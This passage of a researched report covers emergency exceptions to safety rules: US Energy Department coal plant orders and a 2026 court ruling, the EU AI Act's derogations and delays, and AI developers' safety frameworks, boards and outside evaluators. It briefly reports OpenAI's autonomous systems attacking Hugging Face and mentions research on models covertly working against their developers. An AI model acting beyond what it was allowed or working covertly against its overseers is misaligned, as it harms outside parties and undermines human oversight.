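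Britain's neonicotinoid rule avoided part of this problem because farmers needed a new forecast each year, and in 2021 the forecast did not allow them to use the pesticide. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal would make renewals progressively harder even if the evidence stayed the same. Section 202(c) has neither feature, and the cost of renewing an order falls on customers in Michigan and other states rather than on the secretary.

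### The ruling of September 2026

Short orders are also hard to challenge, because each can expire before anyone has reviewed it. Objectors must first ask the Energy Department to reconsider. The department answered objections to the first Campbell order in *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) on September 8, 2025, more than two weeks after the Campbell order expired. It answered objections to the second Campbell order in a document of the same title (2026), two months after that Campbell order expired. Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organisations went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case in May 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would stop section 202(c) from being "carte blanche for a very interested energy secretary". The government's lawyer replied that every order needs substantial evidence, but conceded that the statute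 is open-ended.

On September 11, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy*. Judge Pillard, writing for all three judges, held that the department must identify a risk of substantial harm from too little electricity, and that the risk must require immediate action by the department in particular. Congress left power plant planning to the states, so the federal authority is a last resort for when states, utilities and grid operators cannot or will not respond. The department's reading of the law would let the secretary choose a state's power sources without going through any of the state's planning procedures.

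The court defined "emergency" more strictly than Congress had. Its definition would also make renewals harder, since a slow trend that state planners are already dealing with would no longer qualify as one. Schmitt's objection still partly applies, because someone has to judge how large and how immediate a risk must be, but after this ruling the secretary does not make that judgment alone.

The ruling did not close any plants. It cancelled an order that had expired more than a year earlier, and Campbell was by then running under its sixth order. The department renewed the Centralia order on the day of the decision and the other six plants' orders over the next three months, including Campbell's on November 13. It also asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported that a group of states led by West Virginia supported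 the request, arguing that the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid".

Under the aviation deadlines, a reviewer would have ruled on Campbell in the summer of 2025, before the first order expired. Sixty days may be too short to settle a dispute about electricity supplies across fifteen states, but a court could decide the narrower question of whether there is an emergency much sooner than sixteen months after an order takes effect.

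In early December 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*). The department could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Centralia order, which expires on December 11, is the first to come up for renewal since the refusal.

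## The EU AI Act, 2021 to 2026: exemptions, derogations and delays

The EU's AI Act has a more detailed emergency exception than American electricity law does. It specifies which authority may allow an unassessed AI system to be used, on what grounds, and who may object. But police, armed forces and intelligence services can avoid the Act's checks in other ways, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of those checks.

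The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, where member governments vote, adopted its position in December 2022 and reached a deal with the European Parliament a year later, according to European Sources Online. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. Some of these have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including hiring, policing and border control. Others are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters.

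For most uses on the list, providers do the assessment themselves. *Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, points out that this includes police and border systems, apart from certain biometric ones. National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system once it is on the market. For police and border systems, the data protection authority usually does this.

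### Article 46: use before the assessment is complete

Under *Article 46* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a market surveillance authority may authorise a specific high-risk system in its own country before the system's assessment is finished. The applicant must justify the request, and the authority may grant it only for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment. The Act sets no maximum for that period, whereas EU pesticide law limits each exemption to 120 days.

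The Act's preamble, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure*, justifies the exception on the ground that quick access to new technology may be crucial for health, safety and the environment. Emergency authorisation for medicines in the United States rests on the same argument but lowers the standard of evidence. Article 46 still requires the authority to conclude that a system meets the Act's ordinary requirements for high-risk systems before authorising it.

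A border system would normally go into service on its provider's own assessment, yet if the provider asks for an exception, an outside authority has to examine it. A serious examination may take weeks, which is too long in an emergency. If the authority decides in a day or two, it will probably be relying on the provider's word.

Police and civil protection authorities can avoid this delay by starting to use the system before they have authorisation. They must be able to justify the urgency, either by exceptional reasons of public security or by a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to someone's life or physical safety. They must also request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced.

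The authority must report each authorisation to the Commission and the other member states, though it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the Act treats the authorisation as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country and companies involved and then decides whether the authorisation is justified. If the Commission decides it is not, the national authority must withdraw it.

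Article 46 does not cover AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, which qualify only for the exceptions in their own safety laws. Hospital triage software that counts as a medical device would therefore need an exception under medical device law.

### A border force that cannot wait

Suppose that in spring 2028 police learn that smugglers are hiding people in refrigerated lorries bound for a ferry port. Several people have already suffocated. The border force wants to use an AI system that searches thermal images for hidden people. The provider expects to finish its assessment in ten weeks.

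| Day | What happens | Time limit in article 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The force switches the system on | None, if the threat is imminent |
| 2 | The force requests authorisation | "Without undue delay" |
| 12 | The data protection authority approves three months of use | None |
| 13 | The authority informs the Commission and other countries | None |
| 25 | A neighbouring country objects because its lorries are missing their ferries | 15 days, so by day 28 |
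| 26 | The Commission opens consultations | "Without delay" |
| 70 | The provider completes the assessment | "Without undue delay" |
| Unknown | The Commission decides | None |

The force can use the urgent route only if it counts as a law enforcement authority. The Act defines such authorities as bodies that prevent, detect or prosecute crime. A border force hunting smugglers therefore probably qualifies, while one that only checks visas probably does not. A force outside the definition would have to leave the system off until day 12.

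To approve the system on day 12, the authority must conclude that it meets the Act's requirements, eight weeks before the provider expects to finish showing that it does. The authority may also lack the force's own study of how the system affects people's rights, because Statewatch notes that agencies using the article 46 exception do not have to submit it.

If the authority refuses instead, and the system has picked out 30 lorries a day, officers will already have opened 330 of them. They can delete the images and alerts, but the drivers have already lost the time. If an alert on day 5 led officers to a smuggler, the Act does not say whether the evidence in his lorry counts among the "results" they must discard. A court would probably have to settle that at his trial.

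If the authority approves, the neighbour's objection may achieve little. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, and the force no longer needs the exception once the provider completes the assessment on day 70. The Commission could therefore rule on an authorisation that nobody is using, much as the American court did with the first Campbell order. If the Commission ruled against the authorisation before then, the authority would have to withdraw it. But Statewatch points out that the duty to discard results applies only when an agency started without authorisation and was then refused.

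Only governments and the Commission can object to an authorisation, so the people most affected have no part in this procedure. A driver whose lorry was picked out by an AI system would have to complain to the authority or go to court, and would first have to know that the system had picked it out.

Still, the border force has a good case, because finding people before they suffocate would justify a few hundred pointless searches. The weak point is the period after day 1, because the Act sets a deadline for other countries to object but none for the authority to answer the force. American aviation law, with its five-day review, handles this better.

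### Live facial recognition

The Act's urgent route is tighter for live facial recognition. The Act bans police from using the technology in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. A country must pass its own law allowing any of these uses before its police can rely on them.

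Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they may start without it, but according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, they must request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

Unlike article 46, article 5 therefore sets a fixed deadline for the request and requires the approving body to be independent. Like article 46, it sets no deadline for the decision. Cameras at a large railway station could scan 100,000 faces on the first day, before the police have to request approval. Deleting the data prevents later misuse, but it doesn't help people who missed a demonstration because they were avoiding the cameras.

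Police have been able to use this exception since February 2025 in countries whose law permits it. They must notify the national authorities of each use. The Commission publishes yearly reports that omit sensitive operational data, so the public may learn how often police used the urgent route but not whether the cases were urgent.

### National security and other ways out of the Act

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the whole Act if they are used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who operates the system, so it covers private contractors as well as the army. Nobody has to establish that there is an emergency, notify the Commission or set an end date. If the border force could present the smuggling as purely a matter of national security, it would not need article 46.

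The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that this wording conflicts with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In the 2020 case *La Quadrature du Net*, the court held that national security exempts governments from EU law only when they act without involving private companies. Article 2(3) does not make that distinction, so the court could narrow the exemption.

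She also shows how hard it is to separate national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it covers. The court has defined both by reference to threats to the basic interests of society. It treats a threat to national security as more serious and more specific than the general risk of crime or disorder. That distinction may help a judge reviewing an incident afterwards, but a developer has to decide which law applies before selling the system.

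The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If the police also use an intelligence agency's system against ordinary crime, the Act applies to it. A company that wanted to serve both markets might have to build two versions, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would pay. She suggests that the exclusion may matter more as a display of power by governments than in practice. Her argument is weaker for contractors that sell only to intelligence agencies, because they need only one version. Data protection law still applies to many of the excluded systems.

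Other exclusions are less dramatic but may affect more systems:

- A provider can decide that its system is not high-risk although its use is on the list, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. It must document and register this decision, and it can't do this for a system that profiles people.
- Research and testing before a system reaches the market are outside the Act, except for tests in real-world conditions.
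- European police can use results from AI systems run by foreign governments or international organisations under cooperation agreements, if there are "adequate safeguards" for people's rights. Statewatch calls this data laundering.
- The EU's large databases on visas, borders and asylum have until the end of 2030 to comply, if they go into use before August 2027.

A provider that exempts itself acts much like the triage developer who relabelled the product as appointment software. If authorities notice, they can reclassify the system and fine a provider that claimed the exemption to avoid the rules.

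### How the security exceptions got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only military systems. It already let authorities permit a high-risk system before its assessment, but it did not let police start using one without permission in urgent cases. Member governments added that urgent exception for police and the exclusion for national security in their position of December 2022. Negotiators settled the final wording of article 2(3) near the end of the talks.

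Police forces had lobbied for changes. Statewatch obtained documents in which AI experts from the European Clearing Board, an informal group of police representatives, took credit for "important changes in the Council position" on biometrics, the classification of systems and the publication of systems that police use. The group had reason to exaggerate its influence, but the final Act contains exceptions of the kind it wanted. For example, providers register police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

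Governments had legal and practical reasons for the exceptions. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Act's preamble cites this and the operational needs of the security services. For the military, the preamble describes international law as the more suitable framework. When the Council announced the 2023 deal, it said that police needed to keep using AI in their vital work and to protect confidential operational data. A kidnapper who knows which AI systems the police use may be able to evade those systems.

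These reasons support some secrecy and letting police act before they have permission. They are less convincing for leaving national security systems out of the Act completely, because a judge with security clearance could review an intelligence agency's system after the fact without publishing anything.

Statewatch also objects to the urgent route in principle. It doubts that any AI system can deal with the sudden threats the Act describes, and it thinks that having the exception almost guarantees its use. The doubt seems too strong, because the Act's own list of high-risk uses includes systems that sort emergency calls and dispatch ambulances, and a civil protection agency could well need one during a flood. The prediction is harder to dismiss, because neither article 46 nor article 5 limits how often an agency may claim urgency.

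### How the Commission can overturn or impose a restriction

The Act gives its main restrictive powers to oversight bodies, so using them does not override anyone. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that has reason to think an AI system is dangerous must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to fix or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can ban the system in its own country.

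The Commission can later overrule a national ban. Other countries' authorities have three months to object to the ban, and the Commission can also challenge it. Under the Act's *Article 81*, the Commission must then decide within six months of learning of the ban whether it is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system too, and if not, the country must lift the ban. The periods shrink to 30 and 60 days when the national authority believes the company has broken one of the Act's outright prohibitions, such as the one on manipulative AI.

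A small country's regulator could therefore start a process that removes a product from the whole EU, and the Commission could also make that regulator readmit a product the regulator considers dangerous. Central review makes sense because companies would otherwise face 27 different answers about the same system. But the Commission also promotes the European AI industry, which gives it an interest in the result. Unlike Secretary Sebelius in the Plan B case, it must consult the regulator and the company before deciding. The EU's courts can review its decision.

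A government has 15 days to object to another country's article 46 authorisation, compared with three months to object to a ban. The shorter period makes sense for an authorisation that may last only weeks, but it gives a foreign regulator little time to examine a system it has never seen, especially if the notice leaves out the operational details.

The European Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that does not comply with a request up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

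General-purpose models have no equivalent of article 46, because they don't need approval before release. Article 93 also has practical limits. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers in minutes, but once it has published the weights, the files needed to run the model, it cannot recall the copies.

### The Digital Omnibus: suspension by legislation

In July 2025 executives from dozens of European companies asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no "stop the clock" and no grace period. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

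Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would have applied after the Commission decided that technical standards and other support were ready. Companies would then have had six more months for systems on the list of sensitive uses, and twelve for AI in regulated products. Without that decision, the rules would have applied from December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. The Commission could therefore have chosen, within limits, when these rules took effect.

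Parliament and the member governments removed this choice and made the latest possible dates fixed. Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The text became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) and entered into force on July 27, six days before the rules on listed uses would have started to apply.

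| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Existing high-risk systems for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

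Like the legislature's suspension in the triage example, the delay covered everyone. It required no emergency and no finding about any particular system. Elected politicians also debated it in public, gave reasons and fixed an end date, which are advantages the narrower kinds often lack.

The rules were postponed mainly because the standards were late. These standards turn general duties, such as adequate accuracy, into tests that an engineer can run. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules, so the governments in the Council were postponing the rules partly because some of them had not done their own work on time. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs too much.

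More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider digital plans, which also covered data protection, a historic rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules and asked lawmakers to keep the original dates for some duties. They also opposed a proposal to stop registering systems that providers had declared not to be high-risk. The final law kept this registration but reduced the information that providers must enter.

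The case for some delay was strong, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But the Omnibus also postponed the duty to write down whom a system will affect, what could go wrong and how staff will supervise it. The case for delaying that duty was weaker, because it needs no technical standard. A police force can meet it before engineers agree on how to test accuracy.

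Even after the delay ends, high-risk systems that reached the market before the new dates will not have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 anyway, but private companies' systems have no such deadline. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before the date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company that first sells a CV-screening system in November 2027 could therefore still sell identical copies in 2031 without an assessment.

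This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid changing the design, as with old power plants under the Clean Air Act. Software makers usually need to update their products more often than power companies rebuild plants, so the advantage may not last. But a provider that finds a flaw might hesitate to redesign the system if the change would bring it under the Act.

The commitment problem is milder here than in the triage case. No company could have written the standards alone, so the delay did not simply reward firms that had failed to prepare. But companies help write the standards, and they have seen that late standards can lead to later rules. Firms that believed the Commission's promise in July 2025 and paid for early compliance gained nothing, and may be slower to believe the 2027 date. The new law has no mechanism for another extension, but Parliament and the Council could grant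 one by passing another law.

### Lasting changes in the Omnibus

Some of the Omnibus's changes were permanent. It took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and required the Commission to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028. It also required the Commission to identify, by August 2027, other products whose own safety laws already offer equal protection, and to limit the AI Act's requirements for them. These limits must not reduce the overall level of protection. The Commission makes that judgment first, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision within three months.

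The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects one of these systems violates the Act must ask the AI Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. This could make enforcement more consistent, but a national authority can no longer ban one of these systems first and defend the ban to the Commission afterwards.

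Other changes made the Act stricter. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe linked the ban on "nudification" to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

### No known use of article 46

As of early December 2026, no use of article 46 appears to be on public record. An authority could have granted an exception without the public hearing of it, since it has to inform only the Commission and the other governments. But anyone has little reason to request an exception yet. Article 46 has applied since August 2, 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the Act, but the requirements it would let a system bypass start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the border force could switch on its lorry scanner without an assessment or an exception, as long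 as it obeyed other laws, such as those on data protection. It would then have until August 2030 to make the scanner comply with the Act.

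## AI developers, 2023 to 2026: who can set aside a company's own safety rules

The EU's AI Act doesn't require outside approval for general-purpose models, so most of the rules on when to hold a model back are in the developer's own safety framework. The company writes the framework, decides whether a model meets it and can rewrite it. Some developers have set up boards, committees or trusts to hold management to its promises, and since autumn 2026 two have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

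### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The directors owed their duty to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for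 the dismissal, also signed. On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left.

The vote was lawful. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the board could decide only who held the job. It could not make the staff stay, and Microsoft had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. They could soon have been building the same kind of models at Microsoft, where the board had no say. The directors also kept their reasons to themselves, which gave employees little cause to accept Altman's removal.

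The crisis only partly tested a board's power over safety. WilmerHale found that the board's decision to remove Altman did not come from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had said a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but that when Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information may never learn that someone has skipped a safety review.

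### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first test and report on whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. If it has, they write a second report on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews both reports and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

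The chief executive can go ahead despite disagreeing with the group, or can decide without it, since the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". Management also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so it can replace them, much as the health minister could fill seats on the Board in the triage example.

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can review decisions and demand reports. The framework lets the full board reverse a decision. The committee gained a stronger power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments. One of these commitments lets the committee require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's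 own risk thresholds would permit it.

Other commitments protect the committee's position. The non-profit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and the company must put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to hold no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes.

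These promises are harder to abandon than the framework, because OpenAI made them to officials who could take it to court. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for releases to be delayed, but would not say whether it had ever stopped one, so it is hard to tell how the committee uses its power. A halt could still provoke a revolt like the one in 2023, though employees would probably accept a delay to one model more readily than the loss of their chief executive, especially if the committee explained the danger.

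### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

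Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen. A rival then releases an equally capable model that stops only 60. People OpenAI turns away can use the rival's model, so OpenAI's extra strictness prevents less harm than before but still inconveniences legitimate biologists. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk would hardly change, it could lower its rate to 61.

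That judgment is difficult because some attackers may lack access to the rival's model or be less skilled at using it. OpenAI would also be judging a change that benefits it commercially. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival prevents a race all the way to the bottom, but it sets no minimum margin. The provision also has no expiry date and no rule for what happens if the rival later withdraws its model.

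Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects more generally that the document "isn't much of a commitment" and specifies almost nothing about the tests. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the provision. A company may seldom need a formal exception if it can choose its tests and accept the remaining risk.

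### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

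Under an emergency power in its 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. The test in the October 2024 version was easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

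Anthropic also changed the requirements themselves. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its next level of models, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and few companies could reliably stop such an employee. But people outside the company had little time to object before the narrower rule took effect.

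On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped its unilateral promise to pause. According to TIME, the company now promises to delay development only if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also requires regular reports on the risks from all of Anthropic's released models, with outside review of some, and a published list of safety goals.

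An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones build the most capable models, and the careful company loses its influence over how others use them. This argument is serious, but it could equally have been made in 2023, when Anthropic already had larger rivals. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold once stopping would hurt the company.

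This is the commitment problem again, with the company as both the official and the regulated firm. Anthropic gave up the promise when it was closer to having to keep it. Two weeks before the rewrite, it had written that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that its newest model did not cross the threshold, and there is no evidence that the difficulty of ruling this out caused the rewrite.

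Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In the policy's next revision, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It already had that freedom, since no rule forces a company to train a model, and the clarification gives outsiders no commitment to hold it to.

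In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the organisers cited the abandoned commitments to pause. The statement also accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, among them Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Tegmark. Some signatories want AI to develop faster, so not all of them wanted Anthropic to restore its promise. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but Anthropic announced and defended its change, whereas a company with a vaguer policy can take the same risks without having to withdraw a promise.

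### Anthropic's trust and Google's councils

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's non-profit is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to elect a growing share of the directors, and eventually a majority. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed its approval when choosing reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly.

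None of these new powers lets the trust stop a release. Its strongest power is indirect, since the directors it elects can help remove the chief executive. If employees and investors sided with the chief executive, the trust would face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without its consent. The right to call in reviewers may be more useful, because the trust can use it without starting a dispute over who runs the company.

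Google DeepMind has no comparable body above it because it is part of Alphabet, a listed company. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a critical level of capability, internal councils review the safety case before general release. Google has argued that one company's security measures are worth much less if others do not adopt them. Like OpenAI's provision on rivals, this argument gives the company a reason to relax its measures when its competitors do.

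### What outside evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could tell the public when management has set a rule aside, if management lets them. In June 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. Even so, it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

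In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic and then Altman pledged to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that the evaluations might not achieve much if companies gave the findings little weight in their decisions.

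In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Anthropic can, however, redact non-public information.

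The first results came on November 5 in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers have METR's conclusions and a table describing the missing evidence, but they cannot check the reasoning. In METR's earlier exercise with four developers, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, redactions mattered to the conclusions only where noted.

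METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A company that decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold can avoid the consequences without changing any rule. An outsider with good access has the best chance of noticing this, but METR cannot make Anthropic act on its view.

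OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire will examine models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz (2026) compares to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will have six weeks from early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail.

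| Arrangement | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can tell the public about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Non-public information and conclusions that depend on it | That OpenAI had this right |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether important findings depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Confidential information, and what employees said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm limit its conclusions |
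| Transluce at OpenAI, December 2026 | Non-public information and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI may not demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it can affect when the finding is published. In the principles it published in September, OpenAI asks assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means that customers keep using the product without knowing about the flaw.

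The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models is more serious. A developer may use its most capable models for its own research before it releases them, and outsiders know least about that period. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted report. In 2023 the board had to rely largely on what Altman told it about safety. The committee will now have some evidence that did not come from management, as well as the power to halt a release.

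Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report that managers ignored a safety review might well stay silent. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

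### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before the main training of its next model. It would use the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to make its AI more capable.

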